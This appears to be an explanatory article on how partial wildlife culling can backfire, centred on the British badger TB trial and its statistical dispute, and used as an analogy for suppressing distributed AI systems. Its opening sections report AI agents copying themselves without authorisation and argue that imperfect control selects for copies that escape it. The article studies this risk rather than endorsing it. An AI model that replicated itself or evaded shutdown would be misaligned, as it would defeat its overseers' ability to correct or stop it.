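# Perturbation effects in wildlife culling and pest eradication as a model for suppressing AI

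## Why removing part of a population can make a problem worse

Between 1998 and 2005 the United Kingdom ran a large field trial to test whether killing badgers, which carry bovine tuberculosis, would protect cattle. Where teams killed badgers only around farms with a confirmed case, badger numbers fell, but the rate of newly confirmed tuberculosis in cattle herds was 27% higher than in areas where researchers only surveyed the badgers. Prentice, Marion and colleagues (2014) cite this figure in *Demographic Processes Drive Increases in Wildlife Disease following Population Reduction*.

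Culling means killing wild animals to reduce their number or the harm they do. Governments and landowners cull to keep infection away from livestock, to save crops, or to protect native species from newly arrived ones, and they rarely kill every animal. Removing only some members of a population is partial suppression. It usually helps at least a little, but sometimes it leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing, and ecologists have identified several ways this can happen. The same question now arises for AI systems that run as many copies on many machines, because anyone who tries to shut such a system down may miss some of the copies.

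### Why removal normally works

One reason to expect removal to help is that harm falls roughly in proportion to numbers, so half as many rabbits eat roughly half as much grass. Removal could reduce disease by more than that, because an infection persists only if each infected animal passes it on, on average, to at least one other before it dies or recovers. If animals meet more often where they live closer together, thinning them out lowers that average, and below some density it drops under one and the infection dies out. Suppose each infected animal infects 1.5 others at the present density, and contacts fall in proportion to numbers. Removing a little over a third of the animals, and keeping the population at that level for long enough, would then end the disease with most of the animals still alive. Miguel, Grosbois and colleagues (2020), in *A systemic approach to assess the potential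 and risks of wildlife culling*, give this threshold as the objective of culling.

The predicted effect of culling depends heavily on the assumption about contacts. Some infections, such as sexually transmitted ones, spread according to the share of animals that carry them, regardless of population density. Killing animals at random does not change that share. Miguel and colleagues point out that such a cull does not lower the transmission risk, although the total number of new infections still falls because fewer animals remain to catch the disease.

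The review lists many successes. Australia culled feral water buffalo almost to elimination between 1976 and 1997 and got rid of bovine tuberculosis, helped by the absence of other wild species spreading it. During an American programme of widespread deer hunting, the share of deer with tuberculosis fell from 1.2% in 2005 to an undetectable level in 2010, though a simultaneous ban on feeding deer may have contributed. Even badger culling has worked in some places. In Ireland, a cull across whole areas between 1997 and 2002 led to fewer restrictions on cattle herds.

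### What counts as backfire

Many of the studies in that review compared disease before and after the cull but monitored no comparison area. This is a serious weakness, because disease also rises and falls for other reasons. An infection rate that climbs after a cull might have climbed faster without one. A removal therefore backfires only if the outcome, on a stated measure, is worse than it would have been without the removal. Prentice and colleagues use a mathematical model to make this comparison between the number of infected animals under continuing culling and the number without it. By that test, a cull also backfires if it keeps alive an infection that would otherwise have died out, even if nobody ever sees the disease increase. Under some settings of the model, infection rises above the no-cull level for a while and later settles below it, so whether the cull counts as a backfire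 depends on when the comparison is made.

A cull can fall short of its goal without making the problem worse. From 1999 to 2008, wildlife managers in Tasmania removed Tasmanian devils that showed signs of a facial tumour disease. The removals neither slowed the disease nor reduced its effect on the population, but by the same evidence they did not make the epidemic worse. An American programme that tested deer for tuberculosis and killed only the infected ones brought the disease slightly below the expected level, at a cost of $38,000 for each infected animal. More money or a better test might fix that inefficiency, but neither would fix a cull that backfires, because more of the same effort can then do more damage.

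Harm that moves elsewhere is harder to classify. The British trial tested reactive culling around infected farms and also proactive culling, in which teams killed badgers across a whole area every year. Proactive culling reduced herd breakdowns (the detection of tuberculosis in a herd previously free of it) inside the culling areas, but breakdowns increased outside them. Farmers on either side of the boundary could fairly disagree about whether the policy had succeeded or backfired. Judging the result for the whole country requires adding the two changes together and agreeing on how far outside the culling areas to count.

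The choice of measure can change the verdict just as much as the choice of boundary. Four measures matter most:

- the number of animals left
- the harm they do
- the area affected
- how easy the survivors are to find

The number of animals is often the first thing a cull changes, but it is also often the least informative measure, because killing badgers reduces their number whether or not it reduces the harm they cause. People normally care about the harm. The affected area can change independently of both. In a version of Prentice and colleagues' model that spreads the animals over many sites, removing too few rapidly increased the share of sites with infected animals, which could expose other species living there. The behaviour of the survivors matters too. If a campaign kills nine rats in ten but the remaining tenth refuse every bait, it has reduced the number of rats and probably the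 harm, but the remaining rats will be much harder to eliminate.

*Evolution in Response to Management Increases Invasiveness Among Experimental Populations of Duckweed* (Zallek and Turcotte, 2024) reports an experiment in which genetically diverse populations of duckweed, a small floating plant, evolved in outdoor containers, some under targeted removal and some without it, and were then introduced into established communities. The populations with a history of removal were more invasive, but their effect on the resident species was about the same as that of the other populations. The experiment isolated the effect of evolution, so these results don't include any benefit from having fewer plants while removal was under way.

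Elusive survivors matter more when the goal is eradication than when it is control. Control means holding a population down indefinitely by repeated removal, and wary survivors make that work harder for as long as it continues. Eradication means removing every member of a population from an area that others cannot re-enter. Wary survivors can make eradication fail, because one breeding pair may be enough to start the population again, and a computer program can spread again from a single copy.

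### The perturbation effect and the four routes to backfire

The badger result is a perturbation effect in the strict sense, meaning a rise in disease that occurs because culling the host changes how the survivors move and mix. The badger matters only because it carries a bacterium that infects cattle. AI systems have no obvious counterpart to the bacterium. People who want to suppress a harmful AI system object to the copies themselves, much as a farmer objects to rats. The comparison with AI therefore uses the term in a wider sense, which covers any case where suppression backfires. Badgers are the best-known case in the wildlife literature, but they are less similar to AI than rats, weeds and other pests that do the damage themselves.

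Removal can lead to backfire by four routes:

1. Movement and mixing: culling breaks up social groups, and the survivors travel further, meet more strangers and carry infection to them.
2. Breeding back: with fewer competitors for food and space, the survivors live longer or raise more young, and in the extreme case, overcompensation, they more than replace the dead.
3. Refilling from outside: animals from neighbouring land move into the emptied territory, which ecologists call reinvasion.
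4. Wariness and resistance: removal takes the easiest animals first and leaves those that avoid traps or survive poison, along with their offspring.

Only the first of these is strictly a perturbation effect, and none of them guarantees that removal will make the problem worse. For example, a population that breeds back to 80% of its former size is still smaller than it was before.

### Three things that "distributed AI system" can mean

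A distributed AI system runs as many copies on machines in different places, so no single switch stops them all. People use the term for three rather different situations, and the comparison with animal populations depends heavily on who, if anyone, controls the copying.

The first is an AI agent (a program that pursues a task by taking actions on computers) that copies itself to new machines without permission. This is most like a wild animal because the copies themselves reproduce, and researchers have already shown language models doing this. Cost still limits which models could spread this way. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post that predicts self-replicating AI by the end of 2027, estimates that the hardware needed to run one of the most advanced models costs roughly a million dollars, and argues that cheaper models are more likely to cause trouble.

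In a second situation, one company runs many copies of its own model. The copies may be in data centres far apart, but one operator controls them all. In June 2026 the US government needed to order only one company, Anthropic, when it used an export restriction to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for more than two weeks. A system like this meets the definition only if the operator loses control of some of the copies. Until then, the operator can choose whether to suppress only some of them, whereas partial suppression is the only option for a badger culler.

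Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Thousands of unrelated people may hold copies on private machines that no authority has listed. People spread these models because they find them useful, so any counterpart to breeding or reinvasion depends on people's decisions, including the decision to download a copy because someone has just tried to ban it. This case can overlap with that of self-copying agents, since an agent that copies itself can also run on an open-weight model.

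### Earlier comparisons of AI with pests

Writers have compared AI with weeds, pests and invasive species since at least 2018, when the World Economic Forum published an article about "AI weeds", but the literature is still thin. Most of it uses the comparison as a warning. None of the works below compares partly removing an AI system with leaving it alone, which is needed to show that partial removal can backfire.

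The closest analogy for open-weight models comes from a blog post, DiscoPosse's *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026). The title refers to the toads that Australia imported in 1935 to eat beetles and then could not get rid of. The post argues that if companies restrict their official models too heavily, users will move to versions with fewer safeguards, then modify and merge them in private, which will spread the risk more widely and make it harder to contain. This resembles reinvasion, with users bringing in the replacement models. The post presents this as plausible but does not measure how many users would move.

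In *Python Hunting*, two lawyers, Stone and Stone (2025), apply the analogy to regulation, comparing robots abandoned by their owners with the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades. They propose tagging each machine, requiring kill switches, and charging a licence fee that would later fund a bounty for the machine's capture. They also warn that kill switches and culling may be inadequate where a system has "evolved" to avoid them. The analogy is flawed because an abandoned delivery robot does not reproduce as pythons do. Stone and Stone do allow for machines that replicate, but most of their scheme concerns physical objects that someone can find and carry away.

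*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, treats computer networks as an ecosystem and considers releasing "digital vermin" into it. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. Vermeer regards the idea as speculative and acknowledges that people might lose control of such a tool. The paper also distinguishes containing a rogue AI from eradicating it, because an internet shutdown might stop the AI from spreading but would leave its existing copies in place. Edward Geist, whom Vermeer credits with the concept of digital vermin, has since applied ecology more formally. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems.

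The most developed argument comes from evolutionary biology. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask what would happen if AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will "select most strongly for traits that enable escape from that control". The release compares this to bacteria and pests evolving resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. The phrase "invasive species" comes from press coverage, in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

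Selection for escape is the general form of the fourth route, wariness and resistance. It leaves survivors that are harder to control than the copies people stopped, but a small, elusive remnant may still do far less harm than a large population left alone. Farmers who spray, for example, often end up with resistant insects but still harvest more than if they had never sprayed. Selection leads to backfire only if the remnant also grows back or does more damage than the original population would have done.

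In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that go on to multiply, but disputes how soon this will apply to AI. He argues that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers choose which AI systems to keep and copy, and they can select for docility, as breeders of farm animals did. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They concede that this copying did not arise through evolution. It shows that AI systems can reproduce outside human control, but leaves open whether selection would then act on the copies.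 Their appeal to the precautionary principle is a reason to regulate early, not evidence that selection would occur. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to apply in regulation, because regulators have no reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

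## The badger culling trial and the dispute over its results

Since 2024, statisticians have disputed two findings of Britain's Randomised Badger Culling Trial: that herd breakdowns fell inside the proactive culling areas and that they rose just outside. The finding of a rise has proved less robust.

### How the trial worked

The government commissioned the trial, at a cost of about £49 million, after more than 25 years of uncertainty over whether badgers gave tuberculosis to cattle. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, describe the design and defend the original analysis, which Donnelly had led. An independent group of scientists chose 30 areas with a lot of tuberculosis in cattle, each about 100 square kilometres, and sorted them into ten triplets. In each triplet, they randomly assigned one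 area to proactive culling, one to reactive culling around infected farms and one to no culling. The areas were at least 3 kilometres apart.

In the proactive areas, teams tried to remove as many resident badgers as they could (the target was around 70%) and returned roughly once a year to keep numbers down. The first culls took place at different times between 1998 and 2002, partly because a foot-and-mouth epidemic interrupted the work in 2001. By 4 September 2005, the cut-off for most of the disputed analyses, some triplets had been running for less than three years and one for more than six.

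The trial's main measure was the confirmed breakdown. A breakdown was confirmed if at least one animal showed evidence of exposure to tuberculosis and vets then found typical lesions after slaughter or grew the bacterium in a laboratory. Otherwise, it was recorded as unconfirmed. The scientists fixed their method of analysis before they collected the cattle data, and an independent auditor checked it. Fixing the method in advance helps prevent the common abuse of trying many methods and reporting the one that gives the most striking result, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen method was the best one.

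### What happened to the cattle

An interim analysis in 2003 showed a 27% rise in cattle tuberculosis under reactive culling, and the reactive part of the trial stopped early. The analyses in the current dispute compare only the proactive areas with the unculled ones, so none of them re-estimates that rise. More and colleagues questioned the result in 2007, in *Does reactive badger culling lead to an increase in tuberculosis in cattle?* Trials that stop early after a striking interim result also tend to exaggerate the effect.

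The original analysis estimated 19% fewer confirmed breakdowns inside proactive culling areas than in unculled areas (95% confidence interval 6 to 29%). To measure the effect outside, the analysts compared herds within 2 kilometres of a proactive area with herds within 2 kilometres of an unculled one. Breakdowns were 28.8% more frequent near the proactive areas (interval 5.0 to 57.9%). So even under the original method, the increase outside could have been trivial or very large.

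In the second of their two papers, Mills and colleagues review earlier work which found that the outside effect was worst between the first cull and the first follow-up, and tended to shrink with each later cull. Those earlier analysts added the inside and outside effects and estimated a net harm at first and a net benefit from the fourth annual cull onwards. The proposed explanation is that repeated culling left few badgers to wander off and allowed the rest to settle.

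From a year after the last cull until March 2013, breakdowns were 3.0% lower next to the formerly culled areas than next to the unculled ones. The interval ran from 16.7% lower to 12.9% higher, so no effect was detectable in either direction. Inside the culling areas, the benefit seems to have lasted much longer. One analysis found that breakdowns there were 25.9% lower than in the unculled areas over the post-trial period to 2013, although an earlier one had concluded that the benefit was undetectable by 2010. The effect outside the culling areas disappeared once culling stopped, which Mills and colleagues take as a sign that culling had caused it.

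Whether a cull does more good than harm depends partly on the size of the area culled. A circular area of 100 square kilometres has a 2-kilometre border zone of about 83 square kilometres, almost as much land as the cull itself. If herds and tuberculosis are equally common on both sides of the boundary, the original estimates imply 19 fewer breakdowns inside and 24 more outside for every 100 expected inside, a small net increase. Around a circle of 1,000 square kilometres, the border zone is less than a quarter the size of the culled land, and the same percentages give a net reduction of about 12. If the increase outside were only 10%, even the smaller cull would reduce breakdowns overall. Whether culling on the scale of the trial backfired overall therefore depends on the estimated effect outside the cull, which is the estimate that critics have attacked most successfully.

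### Counts or rates

In *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (2024), Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues object that the original analysis compared numbers of breakdowns without properly allowing for the number of herds. An area with twice as many herds should have roughly twice as many breakdowns, even if culling has no effect. The trial areas were about the same size, but some held far more herds than others.

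The trial's own figures for the land outside show how much this can matter.

| Land within 2 km of | Confirmed breakdowns | Herds | Breakdowns per 100 herds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive areas, all triplets | 307 | 953 | 32 |
| Unculled areas, all triplets | 263 | 898 | 29 |
| Proactive area, triplet B | 65 | 154 | 42 |
| Unculled area, triplet B | 44 | 68 | 65 |

Over the whole trial, the land next to the proactive areas had 17% more breakdowns but also 6% more herds, so it had only 10% more breakdowns per herd. In triplet B, the land next to the culling had 35% fewer breakdowns per herd. Its total number of breakdowns was 48% higher, which looks like a perturbation effect, because it had more than twice as many herds. Across the ten triplets, the land next to the culling had more breakdowns in seven but a higher rate per herd in only five.

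These are raw sums, and neither side relies on them alone, because areas also differed in how much tuberculosis they had before the trial. The original analysis dealt with this using Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. Its model has this form:

log(expected breakdowns) = triplet effect + *a* × culling + *b* × log(past breakdowns) + *c* × log(herds)

The dispute is mostly about *c*, which sets how the expected number of breakdowns changes with the number of herds. If *c* is 1, doubling the herds doubles the expected breakdowns, and if *c* is 0, the number of herds makes no difference. The original analysts estimated *c* from the data and got 0.10 for the land outside the culling areas, which means that doubling the herds would add only about 7% to the breakdowns. Torgerson and colleagues call the equivalent result inside the culling areas not credible. They prefer to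 fix *c* at 1 and count herd-years (the number of herds multiplied by the years of observation), which turns the count into a rate. This change lowers the estimated rise outside the culling areas from 28.8% to about 10%, with an interval from −9.1% to 33.0%.

Mills and colleagues reply that fixing *c* at 1 is itself a strong assumption. If breakdowns don't rise in exact proportion to the number of herds, this assumption will distort the estimate for culling. The estimates of *c* give them some support. In the original outside model, the interval for *c* runs from −0.34 to 0.55, which includes 0 but excludes 1. Even in the critics' best-scoring model, which estimates *c* without any triplet effects, the estimate is 0.61, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.84.

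The odd value of 0.10 may also have a harmless explanation. Places with many herds usually had many breakdowns before the trial too, and the model already adjusts for those earlier breakdowns, which may leave little for the number of herds to explain. With only 20 data points (ten pairs of areas), no model can separate these influences well. The true size of the outside effect probably lies somewhere between the two methods' estimates.

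### Too many parameters, and the wrong breakdowns

Another criticism is overfitting, in which a model has so many parameters, or adjustable numbers, that it fits random variation in one dataset along with any real pattern. The original model for the culling areas had 13 parameters, nine of them for the triplets, and was fitted to 20 data points. Torgerson and colleagues compared models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. For the land outside the culling areas, the original model scored 196.0, while a simple model with no culling effect scored 144.5.

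Mills and colleagues concede that the model without culling does best on this score, but they point out that the score measures how well a model would predict new data, whereas the trial was meant to estimate the effect of a treatment. On a related score that they consider a better test of fit, the gap almost disappears (148.3 against 145.8), and a variant of the original model gets 143.8. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, reply that prediction is what a government needs from an experiment that guides its culling policy.

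The critics' simplest models also drop the triplets and adjust only for herd-years and past tuberculosis. This is harder to defend than the switch to rates, because the scientists had randomised within triplets to give each culled area a nearby area for comparison, and dropping the triplets loses part of the benefit of that matching. It also affects the result inside the culling areas. When Torgerson and colleagues analysed rates but kept the triplets, they still found a barely significant reduction there of between 0.3 and 25% in one model. The rise outside the culling areas was no longer significant even with the triplets kept.

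A model without culling scores better because 20 data points are too few to justify the extra parameter, which does not show that culling had no effect. The critics' interval for the land outside the culling areas extends to a 33% increase, so it includes the original estimate of 28.8%. Torgerson and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the perturbation effect is most likely an artefact of unsuitable analysis.

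Mills and colleagues tried to settle the matter with Bayesian models, which give a direct probability for each possible effect size. Their better-fitting models gave a 93 to 98% probability that proactive culling raised breakdowns outside the culled areas. In their 2025 reply, Torgerson and colleagues reported errors in the code of five of the eight models. Three of these were supposed to fix *c* at 1 but did not, so they in effect repeated the original method. When Torgerson and colleagues corrected one of them, its estimated increase fell from 26.6% to 9.7%. This seriously weakens the claim that the result holds whatever method is used. But one model without triplet effects, whose code did match its description, still gave a central estimate of about a 25% increase, with an interval wide enough to include a modest reduction.

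If the harm outside is concentrated in the early years, it should be clearest in the triplets that had been running for the shortest time. Three triplets had less than three years of data, and in all three the rate of breakdowns per herd was higher next to the proactive area, by 44% when the three are combined. In the other seven triplets, the rates on the two sides were almost the same. This comparison uses only 111 breakdowns and makes no allowance for past tuberculosis, so chance could easily explain the result. Still, it is what one would expect if culling did harm at first and the harm then faded, and it does not depend on comparing counts.

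The two sides also disagree about which breakdowns to count. The original analysts reported in 2006 that proactive culling had no detectable effect on total breakdowns, confirmed and unconfirmed together. Torgerson and colleagues think the total is the better measure. They cite evidence that the skin test used on cattle almost never flags an uninfected animal, while routine meat inspection misses about half of the infected ones. On that view, most unconfirmed breakdowns are real infections that inspectors missed, and leaving them out discards good data.

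That argument has force, but it depends on a nearly perfect test, because even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms when vets test very large numbers of healthy cattle. The result for total breakdowns is also less conclusive than it sounds. Inside the culling areas, its interval runs from about 10% more breakdowns to 23% fewer, which includes both no effect and the full 19% reduction. Using the trial as evidence of backfire is still a problem, however, because the increase outside the culling areas appears clearly only for confirmed breakdowns, and only with some of the models.

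### The government's review

In August 2025 a panel of five scientists delivered an official review of the evidence, *Bovine TB strategy review update* (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, 2025), which updates a report from 2018. Donnelly had sat on the earlier panel but asked to stand down from this one, and another statistician, Bernard Silverman, replaced her.

The panel accepted that rates are more natural to analyse, but thought the critics had not taken their reasoning far enough. It argued that if the question is what share of herds break down, the model should use the odds that a herd breaks down. In the unculled areas there were 478 confirmed breakdowns among 1,268 herds, or 37.7%, which gives odds of about 0.6 to 1. The panel estimated that proactive culling multiplied those odds by 0.75. This lowers the share to 31.1%, a reduction of about 17%, with an interval from 3% to 30%.

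The estimate is close to the original 19%, but the evidence for it is weaker. The original result was significant at the 0.5% level, and the panel's only at the 5% level. On the critics' preferred score, the model with a culling effect scored only 0.3 better than the one without it, which is practically a tie. Another weakness is that the method treats each herd as breaking down at most once, whereas a herd observed for five or six years can recover and break down again. The panel added that reasonable people can disagree about how to analyse such data, and that there is little left to learn from reanalysing a trial this old.

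The panel re-estimated the effect of culling only inside the culling areas. It mentions that the original analysis found an increase outside them in the first two years, which the analysts attributed to perturbation, but its review neither supports nor refutes that finding. *Badger Cull Godfray chaos Sept 25*, by the anti-culling campaign group Protect the Wild, dismisses the panel's model as "unconvincing, and incorrect" and says the perturbation hypothesis has evaporated. The claim about perturbation may yet prove right, but nothing in the panel's analysis supports it.

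Genetic studies provide evidence, independent of these models, that badgers infect cattle. The bacterium mutates as it spreads, so researchers can compare its genome in different animals to estimate which infected which. Godfray and colleagues describe three such studies. At Woodchester Park in Gloucestershire, badgers infected cattle about ten times as often as cattle infected badgers. In the largest study, which used 1,442 genomes from the trial itself, badgers infected cattle about twice as often as the reverse. In a part of Northern Ireland, cattle infected badgers considerably more often than badgers infected cattle. In all three places, most of the spread between cattle happened without involving badgers.

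Culling can have a perturbation effect on cattle only if badgers infect cattle, so the English results leave the hypothesis viable. They also suggest that the effect's importance varies from place to place, and that tuberculosis in cattle can rise or fall substantially for reasons unrelated to badgers.

### The culls that farmers ran from 2013

England returned to culling in 2013, this time as policy, carried out by groups of farmers under licence. A standard licence lasted four years and covered at least 150 square kilometres, a minimum later reduced to 100. Contractors culled for about six weeks a year, mostly by shooting badgers at night, and aimed to leave no more than 30% of the starting population. Natural England, the public body that issues the licences, granted 73 of them, covering almost 33,000 square kilometres. By July 2025 the contractors had killed 247,278 badgers.

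Tuberculosis breakdowns fell in the culled areas, whereas a programme of this size should have shown a rise if partial culling generally made the disease worse. Birch and colleagues (2024), whose work Godfray and colleagues summarise, studied all 52 areas with licences up to 2020. They measured how much breakdowns changed in each area after culling began and compared this with the change over the same period in places where it had not begun. Confirmed breakdowns fell by 56% (interval 41 to 69%). Most of the fall came in the second and third years of culling, and there was no further decline after the fourth. Total breakdowns fell by more than 40%.

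Downs and colleagues (2019) looked for perturbation directly by tracking herds in buffer zones around the first three culls. After four years, total breakdowns inside the culling zones were 51 to 62% lower than in comparison areas in Gloucestershire and 26 to 36% lower in Somerset. Breakdowns also fell in the Gloucestershire buffer zone and did not change significantly in the Somerset one. Dorset had only two years of data, and its results were less consistent. Total breakdowns rose inside the culling zone, though confirmed ones did not, and confirmed breakdowns fell in the buffer zone. None of the three buffer zones showed the increase the trial had led people to expect.

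This could mean that the perturbation effect was never real, that these culls were large or thorough enough to avoid it, or that something else reduced tuberculosis on both sides of the boundary and hid it. The last possibility is serious because farmers and vets were doing much more than culling. From 2017, herds with confirmed breakdowns in the culling areas had to undergo the interferon gamma blood test, which finds many infections that the skin test misses. Between 2017 and 2021, vets used it about 339,000 times and sent an estimated 19,580 cattle to slaughter as a result. Routine testing found 18,578 over the same period, so the blood test roughly doubled the number of infected cattle that vets removed.

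Because culling and better testing arrived in the same places at nearly the same time, no statistical method can determine how much of the 56% is due to each. Godfray and colleagues conclude that the whole package worked and that culling probably contributed. They base this partly on the genetic evidence and partly on the fact that breakdowns had begun to fall before the blood test became compulsory. That seems fair, but the 56% is an estimate for the package, and quoting it as the effect of culling alone misuses it.

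Langton and colleagues (2022), by contrast, compared the culled and unculled parts of the high-risk area year by year from 2013 to 2019 and found no significant effect of culling. Langton is also a co-author of both papers by Torgerson and colleagues. The government's panel found the comparison unconvincing for two reasons. In most years the culled group consisted largely of areas in their first or second year of culling, before any benefit would have built up. New culls also tended to start where tuberculosis was worst, so each new area raised the culled group's average and lowered the unculled group's. Both problems would hide a real benefit, and they would also make it harder to show that culling did harm.

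### Small outbreaks in low-risk country

There is a clearer case of success among the culls licensed for small outbreaks in parts of England that normally have little tuberculosis. Genetic analysis identified a strain from Northern Ireland in both cattle and badgers south of Penrith in Cumbria, where it had arrived by 2014. Intensive culling started in 2018, and 11.1% of the 369 badgers killed that year were carrying the bacterium. By 2020 the measured share had fallen to zero, and the authorities switched from culling to vaccinating the remaining badgers. The area is now on course to lose its hotspot status after five years with no infection reported in wildlife.

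The Cumbrian cull was partial suppression, because it left enough badgers alive for teams to vaccinate 224 of them in 2024, and the disease apparently disappeared from the badgers afterwards. The cull had advantages that the trial areas lacked. The infection was new and confined to a small district, and the teams culled hard from the outset and had a plan for the survivors. Enhanced cattle testing ran alongside the cull, so its effect on herd breakdowns is as hard to isolate as elsewhere, but the fall in infection among the badgers is harder to attribute to cattle tests alone.

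A second outbreak, where Lincolnshire, Nottinghamshire and Leicestershire meet, has been harder to control. Infection in culled badgers fell from 24.5% of 139 animals in 2020 to 4.3% of 46 (two badgers) in 2024. Yet tuberculosis in local cattle remains high, with 163 breakdowns since 2018 over an area somewhat larger than the cull. Reducing the disease in badgers doesn't necessarily reduce it in cattle, particularly if the cattle are mostly infecting one another.

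### Policy at the end of 2026

England has stopped culling badgers. According to ShootingUK's *Badger cull ends* (2026), Natural England confirmed in the summer that it would not renew the last licence. The government formally adopted a new strategy on 5 November. It said that 2026 was the first year in more than a decade without a badger cull, according to Headwaters Wire's *Government adopts strategy to make England bovine TB-free by 2038* (2026). The strategy aims to start vaccinating cattle by 2030 and to vaccinate badgers in priority areas. It also leaves culling open as an option by recommending a framework for any future decision to kill badgers. Bovine TB is still present, and FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026) puts the number of cattle slaughtered in a year at 20,000.

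The government also announced that new herd breakdowns in England had fallen by a fifth compared with the previous 12 months. It is too early to tell whether this means culling was unnecessary, because the trial's post-cull results suggest that the benefits of earlier culls could last for years after culling ends.

Vaccination appeals partly because it avoids the problem the trial raised. Godfray and colleagues report that it does not make badgers range more widely, and one modelling study predicted a steady fall in infection inside the treated area and around it. Modelling also suggests that vaccination works more slowly than culling. One study predicted that vaccination would reduce herd breakdowns by 11% over ten years, and culling by 18%. In Ireland, a field trial from 2011 to 2017 compared areas that switched to vaccination with areas that continued targeted culling. In five of the seven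 counties, vaccination controlled tuberculosis in cattle no worse than culling did.

In the same month, Wales ruled out a mass cull and began surveying wildlife, and a pilot scheme could begin removing some badgers from 2027, according to ShootingUK's *Wales rules out mass badger cull* (2026). *Wales explores targeted badger removal in bovine TB shake-up* (Case, 2026) describes the plan as a mix of testing, vaccination and possible removal of infected animals.

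Northern Ireland tried this approach between 2014 and 2018, on 100 square kilometres of County Down. Teams trapped badgers, tested them on the spot, killed those that tested positive and vaccinated the rest. The test missed about three infected badgers in ten, but infection among badgers still fell from 14% to 2%. The scheme cost between £1 million and £1.5 million a year. Its effect on herd breakdowns was unclear, probably because most of the infected cattle had caught the disease from other cattle.

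## How culling makes survivors move and spread disease

The usual explanation of the perturbation effect has five parts. Badgers live in groups that keep to their own territories. Culling leaves some territories empty or thinly defended. Survivors then travel further and change groups, and infected badgers meet uninfected ones they would otherwise have avoided. As a result, more farms come within reach of an infected badger. Only the evidence for this last part depends on the number of TB breakdowns in cattle herds. Researchers have tested the other four with tracking collars, marked bait and post-mortem examinations, so doubts about the trial's cattle results don't affect that evidence.

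### Territories

Where badgers are common, as in much of south-west England, each group defends its territory by fighting and by leaving scent at latrines. Few badgers move permanently to another group. Infection also tends to stay, often for years, in clusters of one or a few neighbouring groups. *Social group size affects Mycobacterium bovis infection in European badgers (Meles meles)*, by Woodroffe, Donnelly and colleagues, covers 2,696 adult badgers killed in the first proactive culls of the British trial. About a third of the 501 social groups had an infected member, and those groups averaged only 1.7 infected adults.

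Cattle infections followed the same local pattern. According to *Spatial association of Mycobacterium bovis infection in cattle and badgers Meles meles*, infections in cattle and badgers were associated at a scale of 1 to 2 kilometres, roughly the width of one or two badger territories. If territories confine the disease, culling that breaks them down could allow it to spread.

### How far survivors travel

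Researchers can map a badger group's range by leaving bait with coloured markers at its den and then searching for droppings that contain those markers. Woodroffe, Donnelly and colleagues did this in 13 study areas with different levels of culling for *Effects of culling on badger Meles meles spatial organization* (2006). Ranges were consistently larger in the culled areas. On unculled land, groups that lived closer to the edge of a cull had larger ranges, which suggests that culling was the cause.

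GPS collars, unlike bait marking, can show what individual badgers do and what happens during a cull. Ham, Donnelly and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of culling on individual badger Meles meles behaviour*, fitted them to 67 badgers at four sites in Cornwall. Contractors culled badgers at one of the sites in the autumns of 2016 and 2017. Compared with badgers at the same site beforehand and at the unculled sites, the survivors had monthly ranges 61% larger (95% confidence interval 27 to 103%) and visited 45% more fields (15 to 80%). The odds that a badger entered a neighbouring group's territory on a given night were about 20 times higher (10.8 to 36.4). These visits had already increased during the first six-week cull, so a badger shot in the last week may have spent the previous weeks entering other groups' territories.

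The evidence is weaker than these intervals suggest. Ham and colleagues tracked only seven badgers at the culled site after culling began, for 313 badger-nights, compared with 7,930 badger-nights without culling. Because only one site was culled, anything else that changed there in September 2016 would look like an effect of culling. Eight badgers tracked at an unculled site over the same period showed no such change, which makes a regional cause such as the weather unlikely but doesn't rule out a local one.

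Most earlier estimates, which Ham and colleagues compiled, also show larger ranges after culling.

| Cull | Method | Change in range size |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread, central Ireland | Bait marking of groups | 33% larger |
| Widespread, England | Bait marking of groups | 180% larger |
| Localised, England | Bait marking of groups | 74% larger |
| Localised, Gloucestershire, after the first cull | Bait marking of groups | 68% larger |
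| Same Gloucestershire cull, after two years | Radio-tracking of individuals | about 33% smaller |
| Localised, British trial | Radio-tracking of individuals, summer only | 44% larger |
| Widespread, Cornwall | GPS tracking of individuals | 61% larger |

The two Gloucestershire results can both be right. If a few badgers make long trips, their group's droppings will cover a wider area even if the average member stays closer to home. Those few long trips may matter more for the spread of disease than the average distance badgers travel.

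The 44% increase in summer range comes from Riordan, Delahay and colleagues (2011), in *Culling-Induced Changes in Badger (Meles meles) Behaviour, Social Organisation and the Epidemiology*. They radio-tracked 50 badgers in a reactive culling area of the trial and 20 in an unculled one. In the groups that lost members, summer ranges grew from 28 to 41 hectares, but the average range across the seasons shrank from 21 hectares before culling to 9 afterwards.

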